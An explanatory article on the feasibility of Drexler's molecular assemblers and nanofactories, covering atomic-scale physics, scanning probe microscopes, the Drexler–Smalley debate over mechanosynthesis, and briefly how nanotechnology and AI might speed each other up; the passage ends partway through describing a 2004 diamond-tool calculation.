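# Molecular Assembly and Artificial Intelligence: The Feasibility of Drexler's Nanotechnology and Its Bearing on AI

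## What do "nanotechnology" and "molecular assembly" mean?

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at sizes of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres; a nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. Molecular assembly means building things by joining molecules in a planned arrangement. Living cells do this constantly, and chemists do it too, mostly by mixing ingredients and letting the molecules meet by chance. In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed doing it mechanically, with very small machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. The machines would build objects large enough to pick up, with every atom in its planned place. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that such machines could not work. Nobody has built one so far.

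People use "nanotechnology" to mean Drexler's proposal, much of biochemistry, and making computer chips. This causes a lot of confusion, since success in one of these fields may be no evidence about the others.

### How small a nanometre is

A gold atom is about a third of a nanometre across, a strand of DNA is 2.5 nm thick, and a human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nm wide, according to *Just How Small Is “Nano”?*, a page from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme on the subject. Proteins are the folded chain molecules that carry out most of the chemistry in a cell. *"Rule of thumb" for the diameter of "Average" Protein*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, gives their diameter as 4 nm, the length of about a dozen gold atoms in a row.

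The features on a computer chip are bigger than their names suggest. The three leading manufacturers have all begun mass production of "2nm-class" chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains that the number in such names has not matched any physical dimension since about the 22 and 28 nm generation. Intel reports that in its 18A process, which belongs to this class, the gates (the electrodes that switch the transistors on and off) repeat every 50 nm, and the small standard blocks of circuitry are 160 or 180 nm tall. Fifty nanometres is about 150 gold atoms in a row, and a cube of silicon 50 nm on a side holds some six million atoms. Certain layers inside a transistor are only a few nanometres thick, but even there the manufacturer controls only the thickness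 and the average composition, not the position of each atom.

### Bonds, heat and reactive atoms

The atoms in a molecule, or in a hard solid such as diamond or silicon, hold together mainly through covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons. The bond energy is the energy it takes to pull the two atoms apart. A convenient unit for it is the electronvolt (eV), the energy one electron gains in crossing a voltage of one volt. A single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV to break, a bond between carbon and hydrogen a little over 4 eV, and a single bond between two silicon atoms a little over 2 eV.

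Molecules also attract one another without sharing electrons. A hydrogen bond, the attraction between a hydrogen atom in one molecule and (usually) an oxygen or nitrogen atom in another, typically takes a few tenths of an electronvolt or less to break. Van der Waals forces, which act between any two atoms that come close, are weaker for a single pair of atoms but add up over a large area of contact.

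These numbers matter because heat keeps atoms in constant random motion. The typical energy of this motion is kT, the temperature T (measured from absolute zero) multiplied by a constant of nature, k. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 eV, so breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes nearly 140 times the typical thermal energy. Occasionally, though, random motion concentrates far more energy than usual in one spot. The chance that it reaches an energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), where e is about 2.718, and this chance falls extremely fast as E grows.

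An atom in a solid vibrates around ten trillion times a second, and each vibration can be treated as an attempt to escape. At room temperature, an atom takes twenty-odd microseconds on average to get over an energy barrier of 0.5 eV, an hour or two at 1 eV, and tens of thousands of years at 1.5 eV. An undisturbed carbon–carbon bond will in practice never break from room-temperature heat alone. Cooling makes weaker attachments last longer too. At 5 degrees above absolute zero, a common working temperature for the microscopes below, kT is one-sixtieth of its room-temperature value, and atoms that would otherwise wander over a surface stay where the experimenter left them.

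Most molecules are fairly unreactive because all their electrons are in pairs. To form a new bond, they must first loosen an old one, which takes energy. A radical is an atom or molecule with an unpaired electron. When two radicals meet, there is usually little or no energy barrier to bonding. Their unpaired electrons pair up to form a bond, releasing several electronvolts as heat.

A dangling bond is the same thing on the surface of a solid. Each atom inside a silicon crystal is bonded to four neighbours. An atom at the surface lacks some of these neighbours, so it has an unused bond, and almost any molecule that lands there may stick. Experimenters can cap the dangling bonds with hydrogen, which makes the surface much less reactive, and then remove a single hydrogen atom to create a reactive spot where they want one. They work in an extremely good vacuum, because molecules from the air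 would otherwise fill the spot first.

Any scheme for building molecules mechanically relies on radicals and dangling bonds. If two structures will bond wherever they touch, controlling where they touch determines what forms. This is commonly called positional control. Positional control is of little use in an ordinary flask, where a strong radical reacts with the first suitable molecule that bumps into it.

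### The two microscopes

Most of the experimental evidence on placing single atoms comes from two instruments. The first, the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), was built by Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer at IBM in Zurich in 1981. It holds a sharp metal needle, ideally ending in a single atom, a nanometre or less above a surface that conducts electricity. The two do not touch, but a small voltage makes a tiny current flow between them because their electron clouds both extend a little way into the gap. This effect, which classical physics does not allow, is called tunnelling. Binnig and Rohrer explain in their Nobel lecture, *Scanning tunneling microscopy from birth to adolescence*, that the current drops by a factor of about ten for every extra tenth of a nanometre. Nearly all of it therefore passes through whichever atom sticks out furthest, and a second point on the same needle, set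 back by two atoms, carries about a million times less. Piezoelectric elements, which swell or shrink slightly under a voltage, sweep the needle across the surface in parallel lines while a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant. The recorded changes in height form the image. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1986) put the resolution at about 0.2 nm sideways and 0.01 nm in height, the latter a small fraction of an atom's width. With the needle closer or the voltage higher, the same instrument can push, pull or knock loose single atoms.

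The atomic force microscope (AFM) measures force, whereas the STM measures current, so the AFM also works on materials that do not conduct, and even under water. Binnig, Calvin Quate and Christoph Gerber published the first one in 1986. Its tip sits at the end of a small springy beam called a cantilever, which bends under the forces between the tip's atoms and those of the surface. The early instrument used an STM to detect the bending. Later ones bounce a laser off the beam, as the Kavli Prize's *2016 Kavli Prize in Nanoscience* (2016) describes. The tip can drag along the surface, tap it, or vibrate just above it. Work on single atoms mostly uses vibration. A force that changes with height slightly alters the frequency at which the beam vibrates, and the electronics track the change. If the beam is soft, a strong attraction can overcome the spring and snap the tip down onto the surface,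 so many laboratories use a stiff sensor made from a quartz tuning fork. *AFM's path to atomic resolution* gives the stiffness of this "qPlus" sensor as 1,800 newtons per metre, so bending it by one nanometre would take 1.8 millionths of a newton. The forces it has to detect are far smaller. Binnig, Quate and Gerber estimated that a van der Waals bond pulls with about a hundred-billionth of a newton, a figure quoted in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review of two decades of work at the University of Nottingham.

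The tip is the usual source of trouble with both instruments. A real tip can look mangled under an electron microscope, unlike the neat cone ending in one atom that diagrams show, and still work well because one atom protrudes slightly further than the rest. The operator often doesn't know which atoms are at the end, and they may change whenever the tip touches something. The image combines the shape of the surface with the shape and behaviour of the tip. Alonso Perez and colleagues discuss AFM images in which sharp lines between neighbouring molecules look just like bonds, though similar lines appear where no bond exists. A molecule hanging from the end of the tip bends as it passes over the gap, which produces the line. If something on the surface is sharper than the tip, the surface acts as the probe and the image shows the tip.

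### Three things under one name

The official definitions of nanotechnology are broad. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* defines it as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nm, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". *Nanotechnologies* (2023), the vocabulary maintained by the international standards body ISO, adds that the purpose must be to use properties that depend on size and structure and differ from those of single atoms or the same material in bulk. ISO set the lower limit at about 1 nm to avoid counting single atoms, small clusters and individual molecules as "nano-objects". As a result, the basic act in Drexler's proposal, putting an atom or two in place, happens below the official nanoscale.

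Most of what fits the definitions is ordinary industry. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lists water purification systems, solar panels and faster computer chips among the products of nanotechnology, and credits advances in the field with helping to make mRNA vaccines possible. A material in very fine grains or very thin layers may be stronger, conduct heat better or have a different colour than it does in bulk, and manufacturers sell products that use these differences. They control sizes and proportions on average, and two grains from the same batch may differ by thousands of atoms without harm to the product. Chip-making is far more exact, but it also works on matter in bulk. Machines project a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, etch away or add material where the pattern allows, and repeat this for each layer.

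Molecular machines made by chemistry or biology are mostly still laboratory science. Chemists make molecules with parts that rotate or slide. Other researchers redesign proteins, or fold DNA into chosen shapes, a technique called DNA origami. The products can be exact to the atom, since any two copies of the same molecule have the same atoms bonded in the same order. The larger structures form by self-assembly, in which pieces drift in a liquid, collide at random, and stick where their shapes and weak bonds match. A piece in the wrong place is held by only one or two weak bonds, so heat soon shakes it loose, while a piece in the right place is held by many and stays. Moving atoms with a microscope tip is also laboratory science, but there the experimenter chooses the position directly.

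Atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler first called molecular manufacturing, is a proposed way of making products in which the position and bonding of every atom follow a design. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the idea, describes a technology that would use data files to assemble large objects from very small parts and common materials. The central process would be mechanosynthesis, which means making chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules instead of relying on random collisions. A molecular assembler is a proposed nanoscale device that would build structures this way. A nanofactory is a proposed desktop-sized factory in which great numbers of fixed nanoscale machines would make molecular parts and join them into products large enough to hold. Strong covalent bonds would make these products stiff and durable, but they would also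 make mistakes nearly permanent, because room-temperature heat breaks weak bonds but not covalent ones.

Open Philanthropy counts carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large objects. This is a sensible distinction. Drug companies already make tonnes of molecules that are exact to the atom, and chip factories already make objects of visible size to a digital design, but atomically precise manufacturing would do both at once. The 2015 US federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but Open Philanthropy, which cites that figure, found no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing, only work on nearer-term goals that might be relevant to it.

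### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Nanotechnology could supply better computers. Training and running large AI systems takes an enormous amount of calculation, or "compute", and how much anyone can afford depends on chips, which are already a product of nanotechnology in the industrial sense. Better chips could come from refining present methods or, much more speculatively, from machines that build computers atom by atom. Open Philanthropy judged that atomically precise manufacturing, if anyone developed it, would probably make computing, materials and medicine radically cheaper and more capable.

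AI could in turn speed up nanotechnology by designing molecules, predicting which reactions will work, or running laboratory equipment. Alonso Perez and colleagues end their review with an example of the last of these, the growing use of machine learning to automate the handling of microscope tips. Operators spend much of their time pressing a bad tip gently into the surface to reshape it, taking another image, and repeating the process until they can see single atoms. A program that did this reliably would free skilled people for other work and allow longer runs of experiments. Designing a nanofactory is a much larger job, involving machines that nobody has yet been able to test.

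## What did Drexler propose?

Drexler published his proposal in three main versions: a short scientific paper in 1981, a popular book in 1986 and a technical book in 1992. They describe quite different machines. The 1986 version, with its tiny free-floating robots that copy themselves, is the best known, and critics often attacked it while Drexler was defending the 1992 version.

### Feynman's shrinking machines

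The idea of manufacturing at the atomic scale is older than Drexler's proposals. In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech, which the university's magazine printed as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Feynman wanted machinery small enough to make tiny computers, and suggested building it in stages. An operator would use a set of remote-controlled hands, a quarter of normal size, to build a quarter-size lathe and a set of one-sixteenth-size hands, and so on. Irregularities in the parts would matter more at each stage, so the operator would have to improve the precision at every size before going further.

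The hands could also multiply as they got smaller, if each set made ten smaller sets. Feynman calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe, since dividing every dimension by 4,000 divides the volume by 64 billion. He also expected very small parts to stick together, because van der Waals forces matter at that scale and gravity hardly does. A nut unscrewed from its bolt would stay stuck to it.

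Near the end of the talk, Feynman considered arranging individual atoms at will, "within reason", meaning without chemically unstable arrangements. A physicist could then in principle make any substance a chemist asked for by putting the atoms in the right places. Feynman gave no method for placing individual atoms, and shrinking lathes does not provide one, because a lathe tears off chips of metal containing enormous numbers of atoms.

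### Starting from proteins

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed building molecular machines, starting with proteins. Living cells are full of molecular machinery. Bacteria swim using a rotary motor, muscle proteins pull, and the ribosome builds proteins from instructions encoded in a strand of RNA. The ribosome's own proteins, of which there are more than 50 kinds, will assemble themselves correctly in a test tube. If engineers could design new proteins, bacteria could make them, and the parts would assemble into a first generation of machines that held reactive molecules in position. These machines would work in water and build a second generation out of compact, strongly bonded solids. The second generation could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures and use radicals that water would destroy.

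In 1981, Drexler argued that designing a protein is easier than predicting how a natural one will fold, because the designer can choose a sequence that folds predictably. This was his reply to the obvious objection that nobody at the time could predict how natural proteins would fold. Each link in a protein chain can be any of twenty standard amino acids, so a chain of 1,000 links has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, that would still leave 10^600 to choose from. Drexler was right, and biochemists now routinely design new proteins.

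The next step, using protein machines to build the stiff second generation, is much less secure. Drexler argued mostly by analogy with cells and ordinary machines, and acknowledged this in the paper. He pointed to the range of things organic chemists can make and added that a machine could select which bond to change by its position. This is a reason to think the step is possible, but he did not provide a design for it. The physicist Richard Jones, who favours working with proteins and DNA, doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones this way, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review that Open Philanthropy also published.

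### The assemblers of *Engines of Creation*

Drexler's popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), opens with coal and diamonds, which differ in price because their atoms are arranged differently. Drexler proposed machines called assemblers that would rearrange atoms. In one well-known passage, an assembler in a bottle of chemicals builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Both then build copies, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals had not run out long before. The passage was meant to explain why assemblers would make goods abundant, but many readers remembered it as describing a threat.

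Readers also concluded that assemblers could make anything. In a section of the book headed "Universal Assemblers", Drexler wrote that assemblers would let us build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, by Drexler's ally Robert Freitas, quotes the second passage and points out that the term "universal assembler" appears only in that heading and nowhere in the 1992 book. Drexler told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a device able to make any possible object.

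This denial is fair for the later work but only partly fair for *Engines of Creation*, where the word "universal" in a heading gave readers good reason to believe the claim. The phrase "atom by atom" caused similar confusion. Drexler has called it a "technically inaccurate popularization", because his machines would bring reactive molecules together and would never hold a bare atom. The 1981 paper supports him on this point, since it already describes positioning "reactive groups".

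### From floating assemblers to a fixed factory

The technical version began as a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. It became the book *Nanosystems* in 1992. *Nanosystems* starts with the physics of vibration, chemical reactions and friction, then covers bearings, gears, motors and mechanical computers, and combines them into a manufacturing system. Its last part describes ways to build such a system, which still begin with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, as in Drexler's 1981 proposal.

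The manufacturing system is the nanofactory, in which fixed machines pass work from one to the next. Each machine does a narrow job and could not copy itself, although the factory as a whole might. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another ally of Drexler, describe this arrangement in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). It has engineering advantages because machines in a factory can share power, instructions and prepared chemicals, while a free-floating assembler has to contain everything it needs to copy itself. Drexler wrote that nanofactories contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots" in his exchange of letters with Smalley, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) with an introduction by the journalist Rudy Baum.

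*Nanosystems* still includes a floating assembler. Freitas and Merkle describe this "minimal" design as roughly 100 nm across, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Drexler presented it as a step towards the factory.

### Inside the factory

The factory takes in small organic molecules and processes them in several steps. *What is a Nanofactory?*, from the Nanofactory Collaboration that Freitas and Merkle started, suggests natural gas, propane or acetylene as inputs, with traces of other elements.

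1. **Sorting.** A wheel set into the factory wall has pockets around its rim, each shaped to bind one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule outside and carries it round to the inside, where a rod pushes it out. Some wrong molecules get through, so several wheels repeat the selection. If each wheel cut the share of wrong molecules a thousandfold, five in a row would cut it by a factor of 10^15.

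2. **Binding to a carrier.** The machinery bonds each molecule to a holder on a moving belt, which fixes its position and the direction it faces. Further steps along the belt turn it into something reactive. The interior contains no stray molecules for it to react with.

3. **Reacting.** In what Drexler called a mill, one belt carries reactive molecules and another carries unfinished parts. Rollers bring the belts together and press a molecule against the chosen spot on a part. A bond forms, the belts separate, and the empty holder goes back for another load. A mill repeats the same operation endlessly, so it suits parts that the factory needs in huge numbers.

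4. **Making unusual parts.** Programmable arms do the jobs for which a special mill would not be worthwhile. The arm in *Nanosystems* is about 100 nm long and 30 nm wide and has some four million atoms, according to Freitas and Merkle. It presses a loaded molecular tool against the part, then swaps the spent tool for a fresh one that travels up a tube inside the arm.

5. **Joining.** The mills make blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and a micrometre wide (a micrometre is 1,000 nm). Larger arms join these into larger blocks, still larger arms join those, and so on up to a finished object about 20 cm across.

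The last step is convergent assembly. Drexler's system has ten stages in all, each with bigger and slower machines than the one before. In a popular account from 1991, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagined building a car from a thousand pieces, each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, and found that only ten levels would separate the car from molecules. His arithmetic is right, because a thousand pieces make a cube ten pieces wide. Each level therefore multiplies the width by ten, and ten levels increase it from a third of a nanometre to about three metres.

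Merkle later proposed a simpler scheme in which each stage joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide. The number of stages is log₂(product width ÷ starting block width), or about 30 for a one-metre product built from one-nanometre blocks, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If the time for each stage is proportional to the size of what it makes, the final stage takes about as long as all the earlier ones together, so all thirty take only about twice as long as the last one.

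### Why small machines would be fast

Drexler's claims about output depend on a scaling law, a rule for how a machine's performance changes with its size. Suppose an engineer multiplies every dimension of an arm by L, where L is less than one, and keeps the stress on the material the same. The force the arm can exert depends on its cross-section, so it changes as L², while its mass changes as L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it changes as 1/L, and smaller arms accelerate faster. The distance the arm moves changes as L. The time this takes depends on the square root of distance divided by acceleration, so it changes as √(L ÷ 1/L), which is L. A smaller arm therefore completes each motion sooner, because its tip travels a shorter distance at the same speed.

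Drexler told Smalley that scaling down by a factor of a million multiplies productivity per unit mass by the same factor. Suppose a robot arm a metre long weighs 100 kg, sweeps its tip through a metre in one second, and places a 1 kg part on each sweep. An arm a million times shorter, moving its tip at the same speed, would finish a proportionally shorter sweep in a millionth of a second, so it would place a million parts a second. The small arm and each of its parts would weigh 10^18 times less than the large ones. A hundred kilograms of small arms would therefore place a thousand tonnes of parts every second, a million times the output of the large arm.

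His own factory would run far below this rate. If the 100 nm arm moved its tip by its own length a million times a second, the tip would travel at only 10 cm per second. One reason to run slowly is heat, because a kilogram of tiny machines has an enormous area of sliding surfaces, and friction rises with speed. The scaling law treats matter as continuous and leaves out random thermal motion, which does not shrink with the machine. Drexler therefore had to work out separately whether the arm could hit its target.

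### What Drexler calculated and what he assumed

*Nanosystems* begins with a list of capabilities that Drexler says "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable". Rintamaki (2024) reproduces the list in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. The table combines the list's main manufacturing claims with the book's figures for the example factory and for errors, which Freitas and Merkle report.

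| Claim | Figure in *Nanosystems* | Calculated | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | about 0.1 nm | thermal vibration of a stiff arm | someone can build the arm |
| Speed | over a million operations per second per device | motion of the parts, expected reaction rates | suitable reactions exist for each step |
| Errors | about 1 in 10^15 operations in mature systems | chance of a thermal misplacement | no unforeseen side reactions |
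| Output | about 1 kg in about an hour | sizes and speeds of ten stages | all the stages work together |
| Self-copying | about an hour for a 1 kg factory | follows from the output | the factory can make all its own parts |

The figures are at least consistent with one another. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If an arm adds two atoms per operation, a million times a second, it handles its own weight in two seconds, so about half a gram of arms could do the chemistry for a kilogram an hour. The opening list gives a more cautious limit of 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, both for making a kilogram and for doubling the factory.

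In his 1991 popular account, Drexler gave an error rate of one in a trillion and concluded that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". At that rate, with two atoms per operation, a kilogram of diamond would contain some 25 trillion errors. They would be very thinly spread, but about one in twelve micrometre-sized blocks would have a fault. At one error in 10^15, about one in 11,000 blocks would be faulty, and a factory that tested its blocks could discard the bad ones. The small floating assembler can tolerate a far worse rate, one in 10^8, because it has so few atoms that roughly nine in ten copies would still be perfect.

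All of these are calculations, and the error rate did not come from an experiment. A panel of the US National Academies reviewed the proposal in 2006 and, as GiveWell reports, identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. It also concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions that such systems would reach. That seems right, because the factory needs both steady arms and a dependable reaction for every bond in a gear. A calculation can show that a stiff arm would vibrate by less than an atom's width, but not that chemists will find those reactions. Even Phoenix (2003), a supporter, thought in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that earlier designs, including Drexler's, lacked the detail needed to judge whether they were practical.

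### Why diamond?

Most of the machines in *Nanosystems* are made of "diamondoid" material. In Drexler's circle, this word means any stiff, strongly bonded solid like diamond, including silicon carbide and sapphire, though chemists use it for small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists twelve elements for building such materials, of which carbon is the most versatile.

The main attraction of diamond-like solids is their stiffness. Heat shakes every arm, and a floppy one would often bring its molecule to the wrong atom. Proteins are floppy by comparison, and they keep their shape only within a narrow range of temperatures and surroundings. Diamond-like solids survive heat, cold and vacuum. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* puts their strength at more than 50 times that of steel of the same weight. A large diamond crystal is brittle, so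 the products would have an intricate internal structure more like that of a composite.

Choosing diamond-like materials makes the first machine much harder to build. Engineers could copy thousands of protein machines found in biology, but none of them makes diamond, and the easiest way to make diamond-like parts would require already having a nanofactory.

### Factories that make factories

If a 1 kg factory could make all its own parts, it could build a second one in about an hour, and the total would keep doubling every hour. There would be about a tonne of factories after ten hours, a thousand tonnes after twenty, and a million tonnes after thirty. Drexler expected the cost of equipment to fall so far because, although the first factory might take decades of work, it could be turned into a thousand more in ten hours.

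Limited supplies would stop the doubling fairly soon. In the thirtieth hour, the factories would need roughly twice as much natural gas as all the world's wells produce in an hour. They would also need electricity and cooling.

The same dependence on supplies separates a nanofactory from "grey goo", the scenario in which self-copying machines consume living things to make more of themselves. A desktop factory that runs on purified gas and mains electricity cannot escape and feed on plants. Drexler raised the danger of grey goo in *Engines of Creation*, and the idea reached a much wider public in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned about self-copying technologies in *Wired*. Drexler told GiveWell that grey goo could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design the machines for that purpose. Chris Phoenix thought someone would probably try eventually.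 According to Rintamaki, Freitas calculated that the machines would give off enough heat for people to notice them in time to respond.

Drexler and Phoenix considered other dangers more likely and more urgent. GiveWell was particularly concerned about new weapons, which a small group might produce cheaply and in great numbers. Fixing the machines in place does not prevent this, because the factory's owner decides what it makes.

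## What is the fat-and-sticky-fingers problem, and does it rule out assemblers?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic of Drexler's assemblers. He argued that a machine building with atoms would need fingers, and that these would be too fat to fit around the work and too sticky to let go of it. His argument does not rule out assemblers, because most of it concerns a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Part of it still holds, because for every bond in a product, someone has to find a reaction that gives the right result when a machine pushes two molecules together and then pulls them apart.

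### Smalley's argument

Smalley had already made both halves of the argument in a 1997 interview with David Pescovitz for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said that 10 or 20 atoms near the site take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so a machine might have to control 60 motions at once. He also thought the machine could do the job if each fingertip carried a catalyst or an enzyme.

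His article in Scientific American four years later, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), was much blunter. Its subtitle asks how soon we will see Drexler's robots and answers "never". Hal Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted long extracts to a mailing list and thought that people who knew Smalley's criticisms would find nothing new in them. The argument runs as follows:

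1. The electrons that hold atoms together respond to the exact position and identity of every atom nearby. A machine that adds one atom must therefore control all the atoms around it too.
2. Each of those atoms needs a manipulator arm of its own.
3. The reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre on each side. Fingers consist of atoms themselves, so there is no room for enough of them. This is the "fat fingers" problem.
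4. The atoms of a finger stick to the atom it carries, so it will often be impossible to release that atom in the right spot. This is the "sticky fingers" problem.
5. Self-copying mechanical robots are therefore "simply not possible in our world".

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If fingers fail to let go often but not always, an engineer could use the cases that work. Freitas and Merkle also pointed out that neither problem concerns self-copying. Both are objections to mechanosynthesis, so if they held, they would rule out the fixed nanofactory as well as the floating robot.

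### The letters of 2003

Drexler and seven co-authors, including Freitas and Merkle, published a rebuttal in 2001. In 2003 Drexler cited it in an open letter to Smalley, which became the first of four letters that Baum introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December.

Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that he had always proposed to position whole reactive molecules, and that this doesn't require a finger for each atom, just as enzymes and ribosomes don't. He ended by citing Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

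Smalley apologised for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had started his own interest in nanotechnology. He took Drexler to have agreed that fingers could not work, and argued that larger building blocks would make the problem worse because each one contains more atoms to control. He then argued that the comparison with enzymes creates a dilemma. If the assembler uses something like an enzyme, it needs water and can make only the kinds of things living cells make. If it works without water, it relies on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", which Smalley asked Drexler to describe.

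Drexler replied that a nanofactory contains no enzymes, and that the atoms within each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours without anything else holding them. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer must change the conditions or choose something else to build. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details. His letter did not name any reactions, although the magazine printed a drawing of one that he had supplied.

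In the last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction other than the one you want, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He took Drexler's failure to give a working strategy as a tacit admission that there wasn't one, and accused Drexler and his allies of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

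Drexler and Smalley each wanted the other to carry the burden of proof. Freitas and Merkle correctly argued that one workable design would prove assemblers possible, whereas proving them impossible would mean ruling out every design. But this doesn't show whether anyone has a workable design. In the same chapter, they used an analogy with the history of self-copying machines to suggest that the first assembler or nanofactory would appear between 2015 and 2019, but none did.

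### Does every atom need its own finger?

Smalley was right that the fingers would not fit. The arm in *Nanosystems* is about 30 nm wide, and fifteen such arms could not reach into a space one nanometre across. But his second premise, that each atom needs its own arm, is wrong.

Smalley wrote that five to 15 atoms near the site take part in an ordinary reaction. Freitas and Merkle replied that reactions frequently involve only two reactants, one of which can sit on a surface while a single tip moves the other. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a reactant is a whole molecule, and two molecules can easily bring 15 atoms to the site.

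Drexler's answer, that atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, meets the objection. Stretching a single carbon–carbon bond by a tenth of its length takes roughly a third of an electronvolt, about thirteen times the thermal energy at room temperature. A tool that holds one end of a small stiff molecule therefore largely determines where the other atoms go, just as a person who puts a cup on a table positions some 10^25 atoms without gripping each one.

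In Smalley's example of 20 atoms, the energy depends on 60 numbers, three for the position of each atom. A machine holding a tool sets only six of these quantities, the tool's position in three directions and its tilt about three axes. The rest change as the atoms move towards arrangements of lower energy. Chemists picture this energy as a landscape with valleys, in which the reacting atoms move downhill.

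This works only if the valley leads to the right product. Some valleys fork, and a machine that controls six quantities may be unable to control which branch the atoms take. Smalley made this point in his last letter, writing that reactants have to follow a particular path through a many-dimensional space. It is his best argument in the exchange, and it does not depend on his claim about fingers. Positional control fixes where two molecules meet and at what angle, but it cannot make an unsuitable reaction yield the right product.

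The same reasoning answers Smalley's claim that larger building blocks would need even more fingers. The ribosome picks up whole amino acids and joins them in a programmed order without controlling their atoms one by one. Freitas and Merkle add that "atomically precise" describes the product, not the method. They suggest that if single atoms prove hard to handle, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine would only have to join them.

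A modest fat-fingers problem remains because any tool is wider than the atoms it delivers. *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Merkle and Freitas, 2003) describes a design for a small cage-shaped molecule that carries a carbon dimer (two bonded carbon atoms) on top. The cage has "shoulders" that could bump into whatever is beside the target. Replacing two of its six-atom rings with five-atom rings would lift the dimer slightly above the shoulders but put more strain on the tool. No such tool could reach the bottom of a narrow hole, so a builder would have to add atoms in an order that keeps each site open until it is filled.

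### Letting go

The sticky-fingers problem needs a separate answer because even one finger can stick. At the moment of contact, the molecule being placed is bonded to both the tool and the product. When the machine pulls the tool back, both bonds carry the same load, and the weaker one breaks. Similarly, a sticker moves from its backing paper to a jar because the glue holds glass better than waxed paper. Smalley's sticky-fingers problem occurs when the bond to the tool is the stronger one, so the molecule stays on the tool.

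Because of heat, which bond breaks is a matter of probability. If breaking the wrong bond takes more energy than breaking the right one by an amount ΔE, and the two are otherwise alike, the wrong one breaks in a fraction of roughly e^(−ΔE/kT) of attempts. Reaching the error rate of one in 10^15 that Drexler gave for mature systems would require a ΔE of about 0.9 eV at room temperature, or 0.24 eV at 80 K, a little above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen.

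The machine can also weaken the tool's bond before it pulls. In the reaction Drexler supplied for the magazine, a tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond, which consists of two different kinds of bond. Once the carbon has attached to the product, the tool turns 90 degrees. The turn breaks one of the two bonds, because that bond depends on the atoms' electron clouds lining up sideways, and the pull then only has to break the other. A chemist working with a flask cannot grip a molecule and twist it like this.

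Merkle and Freitas used the choice of atoms to weaken their tool's hold on the dimer. Two supporting atoms hold the dimer, and they may be silicon, germanium, tin or lead, which form progressively weaker bonds with carbon. The computed energy needed to remove the dimer falls from 8.8 eV with silicon to 7.8 with germanium, 7.2 with tin and 6.1 with lead. Even the lead version would hold its dimer for roughly 10^90 seconds at room temperature, so dropping it too early is no concern.

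Merkle and Freitas also modeled a tool with carbon as the supporting atoms. It held its dimer slightly less tightly than the silicon tool did, even though carbon bonds to carbon more strongly than silicon does. They attributed this to the two supporting atoms bonding to each other after the dimer leaves, which recovers some of the energy needed to remove it. They warned that a silicon tool might keep its dimer on some diamond surfaces, but their model included only the tool and not the diamond.

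### A tool that took its dimer back

In a 2004 calculation, David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle added the diamond surface. Zyvex Labs' patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* describes the calculation in detail. The model surface had 160 carbon atoms, with 40 hydrogen atoms capping its underside and a bare, reactive top. The team computed the energy as a loaded tool approached the surface, bonded to it and then withdrew.

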